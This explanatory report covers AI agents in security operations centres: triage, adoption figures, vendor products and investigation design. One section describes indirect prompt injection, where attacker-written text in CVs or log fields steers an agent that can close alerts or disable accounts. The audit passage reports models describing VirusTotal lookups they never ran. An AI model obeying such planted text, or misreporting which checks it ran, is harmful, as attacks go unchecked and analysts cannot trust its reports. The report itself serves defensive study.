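# AI agents in security operations centres: deployment, cost and the risk of injected instructions

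## What does a security operations centre do, and what is an AI agent?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers, networks and accounts for signs of attack, and responds when it finds one. Some organisations run their own, while others hire a managed security provider, whose analysts watch several customers' networks at once. Analysts spend much of the day on alerts, the notices that monitoring software produces when something looks wrong, and must decide which of them matter. Since 2023, SOCs have been handing parts of that work to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The first such tools were assistants that answered an analyst's questions. Newer ones are agents that investigate alerts and sometimes act on them. Using language models this way could save a great deal of labour, but the models read text that attackers wrote,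 and their verdicts can determine whether anyone investigates further.

### One alert, from log entry to containment

Suppose an employee who always works in Leeds signs in from Leeds at 9 a.m. and from São Paulo at 10 a.m. The sign-in service records each event as a log entry, which is not yet an alert. Each entry lists the time, the account, the application, the device, the location, the network (IP) address and the browser's description of itself.

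Microsoft's Entra service, which manages sign-ins for many companies, offers a detection called atypical travel that compares the time between two sign-ins with the time the journey between them would take. It also checks whether either location is unusual for that user. It ignores some common causes of false alarms, such as places where colleagues regularly sign in and VPNs, which route a connection through another location. For a new user, it needs 14 days or ten logins, whichever comes sooner, to build up a picture of normal behaviour.

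The flagged sign-in then reaches the SIEM (security information and event management), the system that collects logs from across the network, makes them searchable and applies rules to them. A rule can be very simple. The one published in *Atypical Travel* (Morowczynski and Lee, 2023) checks only the type of risk and fires if the value is "unlikelyTravel". Because the rule can produce false positives, Morowczynski and Lee recommend looking at the flagged session alongside the user's other sign-ins, a judgement that whoever reads the alert has to make.

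A tier 1 analyst, often a junior one, usually reads the alert first and either dismisses it as harmless or escalates it for deeper investigation. For a risky sign-in, for example, Microsoft's *How To* guide suggests checking whether the device, application and browser are normal for the user, whether the user has recently travelled, and whether the IP address belongs to a VPN that the company has approved. The analyst also looks for other unusual activity on the account, such as downloading a large volume of files from a new location. The analyst can ask the user about the sign-in, but the guide warns that email and chat may be compromised too, so the reply could come from whoever stole the account.

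If the answers don't make sense, the case goes to tier 2 or tier 3, where more experienced analysts work out what the intruder did and how far they got. Someone also has to contain the attack, which means limiting the damage. For a stolen account, this means resetting the password, ending open sessions or blocking the user. For an infected laptop, it usually means cutting the machine off from the network with endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which also records activity on laptops and servers. Containment often comes before anyone is certain there was an attack. In Microsoft's guide, the administrator contains the risk first and then determines whether the sign-in was malicious.

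In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues reconstructed an attack from November 2021 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research facility at the University of Illinois. At 03:42 an intruder got into a database server through a username that had no password. The break-in set off no alert. The first alert came at 03:44, when the server began scanning machines elsewhere on the internet. An analyst recognised the attack and cut the server off at 07:11, nearly three and a half hours and about 1,100 alerts later. The delay fits a pattern in the centre's records. More attacks began outside working hours than within them, but analysts discovered most attacks during the working day, with a peak between eight and ten in the morning.

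### Why triage is hard

A thousand alerts from one server sounds hard to miss, until one looks at the rest of the queue. Yang and colleagues counted 115.6 million network alerts at the centre between 2018 and 2022. The daily average was about 134,000 in the first part of that period and 25,000 in the second, from December 2020 to July 2022. They sorted the later alerts by cause:

| Cause of the alert | Share of 14.4 million alerts |
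|---|---|
| Legitimate activity that correctly matched a rule | 48.91% |
| Attack attempts that failed | 27.37% |
| Unknown | 23.72% |
| Successful attacks | 0.01% |

The last row shows 1,114 alerts, but even that figure makes the odds look better than they are. The alerts came from three attacks. The one involving the database server produced 1,101 alerts, and the other two produced 13 in total over 578 days of monitoring.

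Automatic blocking dealt with 45% of the alerts in this period, which left about 13,800 a day for a SOC with nine members. The exact proportions won't carry over to a bank, for example, because the data come from one research centre with a deliberately open network and cover only network monitoring. The unknown quarter may include attacks that nobody noticed. But analysts elsewhere also describe a huge volume of alerts and very few real compromises.

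Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 practitioners from seven SOCs for *99% False Positives*. The title comes from one lead analyst's estimate: "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". But the interviewees used "false positive" to mean two different things. Sometimes a tool raises an alarm although no security-related event took place. More often, the analysts thought, the alert was a *benign trigger*, meaning that the rule matched what its author intended but the activity was legitimate. For example, one rule constantly flagged vulnerable versions of Java because many companies knowingly run old Java. The distinction may explain why Kokulu and colleagues, who interviewed SOC staff in 2019, found them surprisingly unbothered by false positives.

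The distinction matters for automation because a better rule can fix a false alarm but often can't fix a benign trigger. This is because the innocent event and the malicious one look the same in the log, and telling them apart requires a fact about the organisation that the log doesn't contain. One analyst described a surge of unfamiliar network traffic that took up the team's time. The networking staff at the next desk knew nothing about it. Someone had installed a new security tool without telling the SOC.

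Poorly written rules also cause false alarms. Another interviewee had a customer who sold a product called a drop table, apparently a folding side table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, so every sale set off the alarm for SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a website's input. The SOC could not switch the rule off, because a real attack might look the same.

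### The two errors are unequal

An analyst, or a machine doing the analyst's job, can mistakenly escalate a harmless alert or dismiss a real attack. The first mistake wastes the time of a colleague, who checks the evidence, finds a harmless explanation such as a business trip, and closes the case. The second is worse, because dismissing an alert normally ends the investigation. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a closed alert may get no further review, which leaves the attack free to continue.

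The harm from wrongly dismissing an alert depends partly on how many others the intruder sets off. The hijacked database server set off about 1,100, so the Illinois analysts had many chances to catch it. Another of the three attacks, in which someone used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency, produced a single alert, and wrongly dismissing it would have removed the attack from the queue for good. An analyst's decision can also affect later alerts. In Microsoft's system, an analyst who decides that a sign-in was real but harmless can dismiss it, and similar sign-ins will still be evaluated. If she marks it "confirmed safe" instead, similar sign-ins should no longer count as risky. If the sign-in was actually an intruder's, the next one may raise no alert.

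Plain accuracy is therefore a nearly useless measure of triage. On the Illinois figures, a program that dismissed every alert would be right more than 99.9% of the time, if the unknown alerts are counted as harmless, but would miss every known attack. Two other measures are more useful. The *false-negative rate* is the share of real attack alerts that the triager wrongly dismisses, and the *investigation load* is the share of all alerts that it passes on to people. A program that dismisses everything has a false-negative rate of 100% and a load of zero. One that escalates everything has a false-negative rate of zero but a load of 100%, so it saves people no work.

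Passing on a false alarm does less harm than missing an attack, but it still does some. Interviewees at managed providers told Alahmadi and colleagues that analysts pass on a great many alarms for fear of looking incompetent or incurring fines. Somebody has to read those alarms, and people who read too many false ones stop believing them. In 2013 attackers stole customers' card data from the American retailer Target. Its detection software had caught the malware, and the SOC team in Bangalore had correctly escalated the alarm to Minneapolis, but nobody there acted on it.

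### Who chooses the next step

SOCs automated parts of this work long before language models. The clearest difference between the old automation and the new is who decides what happens next.

A *detection rule* makes a comparison that its author chose in advance, and either raises an alert or doesn't. A *playbook* is longer, but its steps are just as fixed. The word originally meant a document for analysts to follow, and many SOCs still use it that way. In a SOAR platform (security orchestration, automation and response), software runs the steps. For the São Paulo login, a playbook might look up the network address, send the employee a confirmation request and block the account if she doesn't respond. If the situation calls for a check that the playbook's author didn't think of, the software won't run it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025),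 a guide for practitioners, warns that a badly configured platform may treat ordinary behaviour as an incident and isolate systems that people need.

An *AI assistant* is a language model that answers questions or summarises evidence but does not start tasks on its own. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, can explain why a user's risk level went up and suggest what to do about it. The analyst still decides what to look at next.

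An *AI agent* is a language model that chooses its own next steps and uses tools, such as log searches, to finish a task. Given the same login, it might, without following a script, search the account's recent activity, find a new rule forwarding her email to an outside address, and look for other accounts that forward mail to the same place. Tsegai and colleagues distinguish agents from earlier triage systems on the same basis, because those systems could take in plenty of context but followed a set procedure and could not decide to fetch more evidence when what they had was insufficient.

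The boundary between an AI agent and a fixed pipeline is blurry in practice. For *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) built a system in which a model picks from four prepared log queries, may write one more, and chooses keywords for a text search. A second call to the model summarises the results. A third returns a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain, or requests another round, up to a limit of two rounds. The researchers call the system agentic but not fully autonomous, which seems right because the model makes choices within a pipeline that people fixed beforehand.

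### Who is allowed to act

How freely an agent investigates is one matter, and what it may change is another. Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, rank AI systems on five levels, from a single fixed response up to continuous planning and learning, and warn that behaviour at the higher levels is harder to predict and audit. That scale mostly measures independence of reasoning. For a SOC it helps to have a second scale, for authority:

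| Authority | What the agent may do about the São Paulo login | What stands between a wrong verdict and its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Search the logs and report its findings | An analyst, who decides what the findings mean |
| Recommends | Also propose a step, such as disabling the account | An analyst, who has to carry out the step |
| Acts after approval | Prepare the step and run it once a person agrees | An analyst's approval |
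| Acts alone | Disable the account itself | Nothing, until someone notices |

The system that Eilertsen and colleagues built is read-only, since it writes its verdict to a file and stops. An agent can be very inventive in its searches and still count as read-only. An agent that closes alerts without review is acting alone on the decision where mistakes do the most harm, but it may look read-only because closing an alert changes nothing on the company's network.

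Human analysts already work under limits of this kind. An analyst at a managed provider told Alahmadi and colleagues, "We don't have the authority to shut down communications"; his team could only notify the customer. SOCs have also been wary of giving software such power. Target's detection tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but the security staff had turned that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues note that most SOCs avoid automatic decisions that might disrupt the business.

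Some software did act alone, including the Illinois centre's automatic blocking. Its designers meant it to act only on high-confidence patterns, but roughly two in five of the alerts it handled were benign triggers, such as scans by outside security firms.

### Indirect prompt injection

Unlike a fixed blocking rule, which does only what its author wrote, a language model takes its directions from text, and it receives its instructions and its evidence as the same kind of text. An attacker can therefore plant *injected instructions*, text meant to be obeyed as a command, in material the model will read. When the text arrives through data the model processes rather than from its user, the attack is an *indirect prompt injection*. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a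 recruiter's system that scores CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him. SQL injection has a reliable fix because a database engine can keep commands and data apart. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, so he argues that prompt injection may never have an equally complete fix. In the worst case, he writes, an attacker could do anything that direct access to the model's tools would allow. A SOC agent's evidence includes log fields that outsiders can fill in, and its tools may let it close an alert or disable an account.

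## How did AI agents enter security operations, and how widely are they used?

How much an attacker could gain from injected instructions depends on how many SOCs use agents and what those agents are allowed to do without human approval. The first SOC products built on large language models appeared in 2023 and did little more than answer questions. By July 2026, companies could buy an agent that locks people out of their accounts without human approval. Nearly everything known about how the products developed between those dates comes from the companies that sell them, which publish far more about speed than about mistakes.

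### From answering questions to triaging alerts

The first assistants came from companies that already sold security software. Microsoft announced Security Copilot in March 2023. Google followed in April with Sec-PaLM, a version of its language model adapted for security work, and CrowdStrike, a maker of EDR software, introduced Charlotte AI in May. These assistants could explain an alert or summarise an incident when an analyst asked, but a person had to take any action.

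In 2023 large companies were still blocking ChatGPT on staff computers for fear of leaking data, according to Axios' *Security teams embrace agentic AI*. Dorothy Li, the Microsoft vice-president responsible for Security Copilot, told Axios that its early users kept to narrow jobs such as summarising a recent incident. As they grew more comfortable, some let Copilot automate as much of their workflow as possible, often for phishing alerts and software vulnerability notices. Li said this inspired Microsoft to build agents.

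Agents became a product category in early 2025. In February, CrowdStrike added an agent that triages alerts for a customer's SOC. In March, Microsoft announced 11 agents for Security Copilot, with a preview starting in April. The security company Trend Micro had already released autonomous agents in 2024, so the date of the first agent depends on which vendor's marketing one uses.

Agents work without being prompted. CrowdStrike's agent assesses which alerts are real as they come in, which the company estimated would save a customer more than 40 hours of manual work a week. Agents still needed human permission to act on their findings, at least in principle, since Axios described them as taking "approved actions". Elia Zaitsev, CrowdStrike's chief technology officer, said the company compares its agents' conclusions with those of its own analysts before release.

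Start-ups took on the tier 1 analyst's job more directly. According to a sponsored article in GeekWire, Dropzone AI's product sorts and scores alerts, removes duplicates and carries out the first investigation using data from the customer's other security tools. It then passes the results to a human analyst. BizTechReports' *AI Agents Are Redefining Cybersecurity for Mid-Market Companies* (2025) describes agents from Simbian that could also take action under guidance from a customer's staff. Simbian aimed them at mid-sized companies that can't call in a top incident-response firm the way a global corporation would.

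Simbian's agents also read a customer's internal documents, including its approval chains and seasonal constraints. This could help with benign triggers, because the documents may contain facts about the organisation that logs leave out. The agents would probably still have missed the security tool that someone installed without telling the SOC, unless that person had written it down.

By autumn 2025 vendors were marketing teams of agents. CrowdStrike announced seven new ones as part of what it called the "agentic SOC", in which they would work alongside people and agents that customers built themselves. One ranks a company's software vulnerabilities to advise staff on what to fix first. CrowdStrike described all seven as "always under human command". They weren't yet on sale, but CrowdStrike said customers would get them "soon".

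In 2026 the word "agentic" spread to features that may not involve an agent. For example, IT Business Net's *Huntress Unleashes Wave of Agentic Security Platform Innovations* (2026), a November press release from the managed security provider Huntress, describes several new features. One automatically disables applications that attackers have compromised in a customer's Microsoft 365 environment. Another blocks sign-ins from a hosting or proxy service on the same day Huntress confirms that attackers are signing in through it, for every eligible customer that has opted in. Both features change customers' systems, but Huntress doesn't attribute either to an AI agent, and a playbook could do the same. A customer might still say in a survey, in good faith, that it uses agentic AI.

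Few of these companies promise a SOC without people. Peter Firstbrook of the research firm Gartner went further at its 2026 security summit, saying that "there will not be a fully agentic SOC". Huntress quotes him in *What I Took Away from Gartner Security & Risk Management Summit 2026* and welcomes the prediction. Huntress has a commercial interest here, because it sells the work of human analysts together with that of its agents.

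### Huntress: agents that investigate

In March 2026, Huntress ran just under 20 agents alongside a SOC of 50 people. Together they served 240,000 customers, or 4,800 per person in the SOC. These figures come from a Business Insider report of 24 March, which the news site Claw Times summarised.

The agents handled threats to user accounts, such as the São Paulo login. An unusual sign-in or an unauthorised inbox rule starts an orchestrating agent, which divides the investigation among 12 sub-agents. These pull data, analyse patterns of activity and look for techniques intruders use to avoid detection. The orchestrating agent then classifies the activity as malicious or benign, or hands the case to a person if the evidence is unclear. Once the findings pass a quality check, the system writes up the incident for the customer. Eric Stride, the company's chief security officer, said the process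 used to take 20 to 30 minutes by hand and now takes minutes.

The system produced about 10,000 incident reports a month. At the old speed, that would have taken between 3,300 and 5,000 hours, or around half the monthly hours of 50 full-time staff. But the agents struggled with vague tasks, gave inconsistent answers on complex threats such as ransomware, and could not make high-risk decisions without human oversight.

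Huntress has since named the system Athena and enlarged it. *Introducing Athena, Our Agentic SOC Analyst* describes more than 40 agents, which draw on evidence from laptops, servers and logs as well as user accounts. Athena groups related alerts before it investigates, so that analysts don't get a separate case for every alert from one break-in. It also chooses and follows playbooks that suit each case, which human analysts write and maintain. Athena therefore combines old and new automation, running scripted steps within an investigation that the agents put together.

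Huntress has given different accounts of who makes the final decision. Its undated article *The problem isn't AI autonomy, it's autonomy without accountability* says that "human analysts are in charge of every verdict and response decision". But according to *Meet Athena*, Athena automatically sends a customer an incident report if several independent checks point to the same conclusion with high confidence. Only the remaining cases go to an analyst, who can override Athena at any time. Huntress' main product page says its detection software and AI handle many threats completely.

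The accounts are consistent only if being "in charge" means deciding in advance which kinds of case Athena may finish alone. The company says analysts make that decision, but a customer who read the first description would reasonably expect a person to have looked at the case.

Huntress's best-known figure has also changed. According to the Claw Times summary, the agents cut analysts' workload by 90% on more than a third of investigations. If all investigations took equally long, that would reduce the workload across the SOC by about 30%. On its own pages, Huntress claims a 90% cut in the time it takes to generate an incident report, which may be only part of the work of an investigation.

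Huntress also says that about 2% fewer reports are rejected than when people did all the work. That is mildly reassuring about the reports Athena writes, but the figure doesn't cover attacks that Athena wrongly judged benign, because those produce no report to reject.

### Blackpoint: an agent that contains attacks

Athena's investigations usually end in a report, but the agent that Blackpoint Cyber released on 8 July 2026 can end an investigation by suspending an account. Blackpoint sells to managed service providers, which run IT for other businesses, and the agent protects those businesses' Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts.

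Blackpoint Cyber's *The Clock Is Ticking* describes how an AI agent contains attacks. A machine-learning filter first separates likely threats from noise. If the evidence for a known attack pattern passes a confidence threshold, the agent suspends the account, forces a password reset, disrupts open sessions and records its reasoning. Otherwise, a human analyst gets the case along with the agent's reasoning so far. The agent contains an attack in less than two minutes on average, and in as little as 21 seconds.

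*Blackpoint Cyber CEO Says New AI SOC Agent Marks Next Evolution* (Fairfield, 2026) includes impossible travel among the patterns. The employee from Leeds could therefore lose access to her email before anyone had looked at the alert. She would want this if an intruder in São Paulo had her password, but not if she were using a VPN that the system didn't know about.

The case for letting software act alone is strongest at night, when offices are closed. The intruder at the Illinois research centre struck before dawn and controlled the database server for over three hours. Blackpoint's agent covers user accounts and would not have stopped that attack, but intruders can also use stolen accounts after hours.

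Blackpoint says the agent ran alongside its analysts, without acting, until its recommendations consistently matched their judgement. That is a sensible test, but the company doesn't report how often they agreed, what the threshold was or how many accounts were wrongly suspended. If the filter mistakes a real attack for noise, the attack may never reach the agent or an analyst.

Blackpoint's article describes training on millions of accounts and thousands of breaches, but the press release from the same day (Blackpoint Cyber, 2026) gives nearly a million accounts and hundreds of breaches. The article also calls the agent "our first" generally available autonomous response capability, while the press release calls it "the first". The press release's claim is hard to accept because the Illinois centre introduced automatic blocking years earlier.

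It's also unclear how much this product acts as an agent. The response Blackpoint describes is always the same few steps, as in a playbook, and the company doesn't explain how far the system chooses its own searches. But the AI clearly decides whether to carry out those steps, which puts the product at the top of the scale of authority, however independently it investigates.

### What counts as using AI

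In recent surveys, the share of security teams using AI ranges from 25% to 79%. Much of this variation comes from differences in the questions, and the organisations running the surveys also have different interests.

Dropzone AI, Prophet Security and Crogl all sell AI to SOCs. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports Dropzone's survey, and *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored* (Davison, 2026) covers Prophet's survey of 250 people. CIO Dive reported that Crogl commissioned the Ponemon Institute to survey 649 practitioners in North America. Flashpoint, a threat intelligence company, asked specifically about agentic AI, and *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) describes the results.

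Two other organisations have less to gain from high numbers: the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, and ISC2, which certifies them. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports on a SANS survey of 444 SOC practitioners. *SANS Warns of AI Governance Gap as Use by Security Teams Surges* (Muncaster, 2026) covers a separate SANS survey on AI in security. SANS has interests of its own, since it has sponsors and tends to recommend more training, but it doesn't sell AI analysts.

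| What respondents report | Share | Survey | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any use of AI or machine learning in the SOC | 79% | SANS, SOC survey | Crowley |
| Active use of AI in cybersecurity strategy | 78% | SANS, AI survey | Muncaster |
| Some form of AI | 62% | Ponemon Institute for Crogl | CIO Dive |
| AI in day-to-day SOC work | 40% | ViB for Prophet Security | Davison |
| AI in full production in the SOC | 39% | Dropzone AI | Kelly |
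| AI as a defined part of SOC operations | 36% | SANS, SOC survey | Crowley |
| AI security tools built into operations | 30% | ISC2 | Claw Times |
| Agentic AI in active use | 25% | Flashpoint | Palmer |

The SANS SOC survey shows the effect of the definition most clearly, because its 79% and 36% come from the same question. SANS asked whether AI or machine learning was a defined part of respondents' SOC operations. Of those who answered, 36% said yes, and another 43% said no but used such tools anyway. The rest either had a ban or weren't sure. The figure more than doubles if one counts analysts who use AI on their own initiative, often without rules or any systematic check on the answers.

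Even the 36% could include SOCs that don't use language models, because machine learning also covers the statistical methods that SOCs used to spot unusual behaviour long before ChatGPT.

The 78% in the SANS AI survey is broader still, since it covers cybersecurity as a whole. Respondents named training staff to recognise threats as one of the areas where AI works best, and that has little to do with investigating alerts. The growth in use, from 50% in 2025 to 78% a year later, is more informative than the level itself. The share reporting "significant shortcomings" in threat detection and response also rose, from 45% to 63%.

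Surveys by Prophet, Dropzone and SANS put regular use of AI in the SOC at 40%, 39% and 36% respectively. About two in five seems a fair estimate, although two of the three surveys come from companies that would benefit if adoption looked widespread. It is harder to say how much of that use involves agents. Dropzone also found that 39% of respondents use AI for autonomous investigations, which seems to describe agents, but Dropzone sells autonomous investigations and its respondents may not be typical.

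Flashpoint's 25% is the best available figure for agents in autumn 2026, because Flashpoint asked about agents specifically. Another 20% of its respondents were running a closed pilot, 35% were considering adoption within the next one to two years, and 20% had no plans. Teams using or piloting agents gave them tasks such as retrieving information and prioritising alerts, but also blocking IP addresses and updating blacklists. Many were wary of giving an agent more authority than that, and one respondent said that a confidently wrong agent is worse than a slow one.

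None of these figures measures how many SOCs let an agent contain an attack without approval. Some organisations can do this with Blackpoint's product, and some of Flashpoint's respondents use AI that takes automated action. The share of SOCs that allow it could be a few per cent or most of the 25%.

Adding pilots and plans to the total would overstate current use. In Prophet's survey, 40% of respondents were already using AI and another 56% were evaluating or piloting it, so counting both groups would put adoption at 96%. But SOCs often don't do what they plan to do, and Crowley notes that for three years running, more respondents expected to move their SOC to the cloud than went on to do so.

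*State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports that 46% of the teams in Prophet's survey that had built their own AI tools had scrapped or replaced them. Prophet sells ready-made tools, so it had a commercial incentive to publish that figure. In the SANS survey, 20% of respondents build their own tools, 38% use vendors' products unchanged and 31% customise vendors' products.

### The alerts that nobody investigates

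Vendors' main argument for agents is that people can't keep up with alerts. According to Dropzone, SOCs never investigate or validate 55% of alerts, and only 2% of organisations fully investigate every one. Among other vendors, Prophet puts the uninvestigated share at 28%, while Crogl's survey implies 63%. A survey of 1,450 people for Vectra AI, reported in TechIntelPro's *Vectra AI 2026 Report Reveals Persistent Gap* (2026), also implies 63%.

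One reason is probably that the companies surveyed different kinds of SOC. Prophet's median organisation received roughly 100 alerts a day, whereas the average was 2,992 in Vectra's survey and 4,330 in Crogl's. A few very large SOCs can pull an average far above the median. The surveys also used different wording, and a SOC may have investigated an alert that it has not "addressed".

According to Davison's headline, more alerts are being ignored as AI adoption grows, but the share of uninvestigated alerts in Prophet's own surveys fell. It was 40% a year earlier, according to Kohgadai (2025), in *6 Key Takeaways from the AI in SOC Survey Report*. AI may have helped, as 72% of respondents already using it said it had cut investigation time by at least a quarter. But the two surveys drew on different samples, and disabling detection rules can also lower the share, because alerts that are never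 raised aren't counted as uninvestigated. In the 2026 survey, 40% of respondents said their organisations had disabled detection rules, or considered it, because they lacked the staff to investigate the resulting alerts.

Most alerts at the Illinois centre were harmless or came from failed attacks, so an unread alert isn't always a failure. But the cryptocurrency mining attack there set off only one alert, and a SOC that skips half its alerts at random has a 50% chance of missing it. In Prophet's survey, 60% of respondents said an uninvestigated alert had later turned into a serious incident. An agent that reads every alert could catch some of these incidents, as long as it doesn't dismiss the alerts.

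### Agents that arrive through a provider

Surveys of SOC staff miss organisations that have no SOC. Many small businesses pay a provider to monitor their systems, and Crowley notes that organisations with a SOC often hire one too, to cover nights or do the first triage. If the provider adopts agents, its customers' alerts go to those agents, whether or not the customers have considered this.

Huntress alone had nearly 300,000 business customers by November 2026. Not all of them buy every service, so it's unclear how many have Athena investigating their alerts. Blackpoint includes its agent in every tier of its identity protection service at no extra charge. A dental practice whose IT provider uses Blackpoint, for example, could have an agent that can suspend its staff's accounts, but the practice would not be included in a survey of SOCs.

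## How does an agent investigate an alert?

Before an agent closes an alert or suspends someone's account, it has to gather evidence. Most agents read the alert, choose a search and use each result to choose the next search. They stop when they have a verdict and reasons for it.

In the experiment by Tsegai and colleagues, each agent started with one alert and had five tools. One fetched other alerts from the same rule or machine, and another traced a username or IP address through the records. Two others counted alerts and looked for unusual patterns, and the last matched identifiers to machines. The agent then had to escalate or dismiss the alert and justify its decision.

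To run a search, the language model writes a request that names a tool and the values to look up. An ordinary program then runs the search and adds the result to the conversation. In an example from Elastic, a company that sells a SIEM and tests language models on security work, the model receives a file's hash, a fingerprint computed from the file's contents. The model writes that it will look up the hash on VirusTotal, a service that checks files against many antivirus engines, and requests the lookup. The result shows that 65 engines flagged the file as malicious and three did not. The model then writes its answer.

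### Why the context grows

A language model stores nothing between calls, so the program running it must resend the whole conversation each time. On the fifth call, the input contains the model's standing instructions, tool descriptions, the alert, and every search and result so far. According to Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications*, a complex investigation can take hundreds of calls and produce megabytes of output. This can exceed the context window, the most text a model can process at once, and answers may get worse even before that point.

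Token use therefore grows faster than the number of calls in an investigation. If the first call contains *s* tokens and each step adds *d* more, the model processes *ns* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens over *n* calls. With 5,000 tokens at the start and 2,000 more per step, four calls take 32,000 tokens and 12 calls take 192,000, six times as many.

One way to limit the growth is to shorten what the model sees. The system that Tsegai and colleagues designed shows its investigating agent the newest result in full and only summaries of earlier ones, while a separate ledger preserves the evidence. Slack gives its agents a journal of decisions, a review of the findings and a timeline, and passes no conversation history between them. However, a summary may drop a detail that only becomes important later.

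An agent also needs a rule for when to stop. Elastic told one of its agents to aim for five to ten rounds and never exceed 12, but it made 14 to 19 model calls because it kept finding more to check. Elastic replaced the limit with three named steps and an instruction to give a verdict after them, even if some hypotheses remained unchecked. The agent then made seven to nine calls. This saves a lot of work, but the agent will sometimes stop before checking the correct hypothesis.

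### Elastic's pipeline

Elastic's own security team uses agents to triage tens of thousands of alerts a month. The company sells the software the agents run on, so its account is partly an advertisement, but it's unusually detailed. A fixed program, which Elastic calls a workflow, receives each alert and decides which steps to run. The agents work only within those steps.

The workflow first tries to close the alert without AI. Detection engineers label each rule with the kinds of harmless explanation to look for. The workflow checks for these with database queries, running up to 16 for an alert involving an IP address. One query looks for a low-risk sign-in from the same address in the past 24 hours. If the query finds one, the workflow closes the alert and records the reason.

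Queries use no tokens and always return the same answer for the same data, but that answer can be wrong. The published query matches the address without checking the user, so if an intruder took over an office laptop, a colleague's normal sign-in from the same network could be enough to close the alert.

If no query closes the alert, the workflow collects background information. It draws on 15 or more data sources according to Jewitt's *Inside Elastic InfoSec's agentic SOC*, and more than 20 according to Elastic's companion article. For the São Paulo login, the workflow would look up the employee's job, usual location and assigned computers, and where she had signed in over the past week. It would also look for activity from the São Paulo address in the company's cloud services, other alerts from the past 72 hours, and similar cases that analysts had already closed. The workflow puts all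 this in a note for the agents, so they don't have to make model calls to find it.

A triage agent reads the note, then must label the alert a true or false positive, rate it as malicious, suspicious, unknown or benign, and state high or low confidence. If it is highly confident that the alert is a false positive, the workflow closes the alert on this agent's judgement alone, with no analyst involved. This usually happens within a minute of the alert firing and uses about 50,000 tokens. In the customer product that Elastic's *Journey to AlertZero* describes, however, automatic closing is off until the customer turns it on.

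For every other alert, the workflow opens a case file and calls specialised agents. Elastic lists 11, each for a particular source of evidence, such as Windows laptops or Amazon's cloud, and the workflow runs only the relevant ones. The macOS agent has 120 seconds to document what happened on an Apple computer. Its main job is to trace *process ancestry*, meaning which program started the suspicious one, and which program started that. A command that looks alarming may be routine if a software installer ran it, but not if an email attachment did.

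The macOS agent goes back at most two steps and stops early at certain programs that start many others. It also looks for scripts running from temporary folders and for programs set to launch automatically. Elastic forbids it to report whether any of this is malicious, so that one specialist agent's interpretation doesn't bias the final verdict.

A final review agent makes that judgement. It can read the case file and Elastic's published threat research, but it can't search the logs. It writes a report for the analyst with a verdict, a timeline and recommended actions. If the agent is highly confident that the alert was a false positive, the workflow also closes the case.

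Elastic says that limiting the agent to the case file prevents it from hallucinating, which seems too strong because a model can still misread the file or invent something that isn't in it. The limit also stops the agent from filling gaps it notices in the evidence, whereas in some other designs a reviewing agent can ask for more searches.

### Specialised agents against a general one

Elastic also built a single agent that can load any of 14 written methods, which Elastic calls skills. The agent has short, general instructions and chooses a skill after reading the alert. Loading a skill takes a model call and adds 600 to 1,500 tokens, which stay in the conversation.

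This design is easier to build and extend, because covering a new kind of evidence means writing one more skill. Jewitt recommends it for analysts who want to explore an alert in conversation, since they can move from examining a laptop to examining a suspicious sign-in without switching agents. He prefers the specialist agents for automatic triage.

He compared the general agent with the macOS specialist on four macOS alerts, running each agent once on each alert. The first four rows are averages or approximate shares:

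| Measure | macOS specialist | General agent with 14 skills |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 4 | 12 |
| Time | 41 seconds | 148 seconds |
| Tokens | 43,333 | 346,767 |
| Calls spent only on reasoning | 25% | 57–60% |
| Process ancestry traced | 4 of 4 runs | 2 of 4 runs |

The general agent made three times as many calls as the specialist but used eight times as many tokens, because its conversation kept growing. It averaged about 29,000 tokens per call, compared with the specialist's 11,000. More than half of the general agent's calls gathered no new evidence.

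Four alerts is a tiny sample, and Jewitt warns against treating the ratios as precise. The agents differed on process ancestry in only two cases. If they were equally good at it, both failures would fall on the general agent by chance one time in four. The differences in calls and time are more convincing because they are large and have an obvious cause.

The test also favoured the specialist. Jewitt picked alerts that needed only one method, so the general agent's flexibility couldn't help it. The specialist's figures leave out the real pipeline's final review, but the gap would probably remain if they included it. Jewitt's estimate for a Windows alert includes the review and is still 113,000 tokens, against 649,000 for the general agent. He doesn't report whether either agent's conclusions were correct.

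### Reproducibility

Jewitt presents the four successful traces as evidence that the specialist's work is reproducible on identical input, but the test can't show this because the specialist saw each alert only once. Measuring reproducibility would require giving the same agent the same alert many times. Customers of Google's security platform could try this with a button that, according to Google's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*, reruns an investigation and keeps each result as a separate entry.

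Written steps may still make an agent more consistent. Engineers at Slack, who use agents to protect the company's own messaging service, started in May 2025 with little more than a 300-word prompt. The results were sometimes excellent, but sometimes the agent jumped to a convenient conclusion. Telling it to question its evidence had mixed success, so the engineers made that a separate task with its own model call, and the agent became much more predictable.

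But a fixed method has the same weakness as a playbook. Slack's agents once investigated a suspicious command by tracing the chain of programs behind it. The command was legitimate, but elsewhere in the chain the agents found an exposed credential, which Slack then had the responsible team fix. An agent told to stop after tracing two steps might have missed it.

Google's agent combines the two approaches. It assesses the alert, closes the investigation if the risk is low, and otherwise runs several standard checks in parallel. It then plans further searches based on the results. An investigation takes 60 seconds on average and at most 20 minutes. The later searches let the agent follow an unexpected lead, but two runs on the same alert are also most likely to differ at this stage.

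### Audit

Reviewers need a record of what an agent did, because a model can confidently describe a check it never ran. Elastic found models declaring a file malicious or benign without looking it up on VirusTotal. In its tests, an answer that lacks the necessary tool calls can score at most six out of ten, however plausible it sounds.

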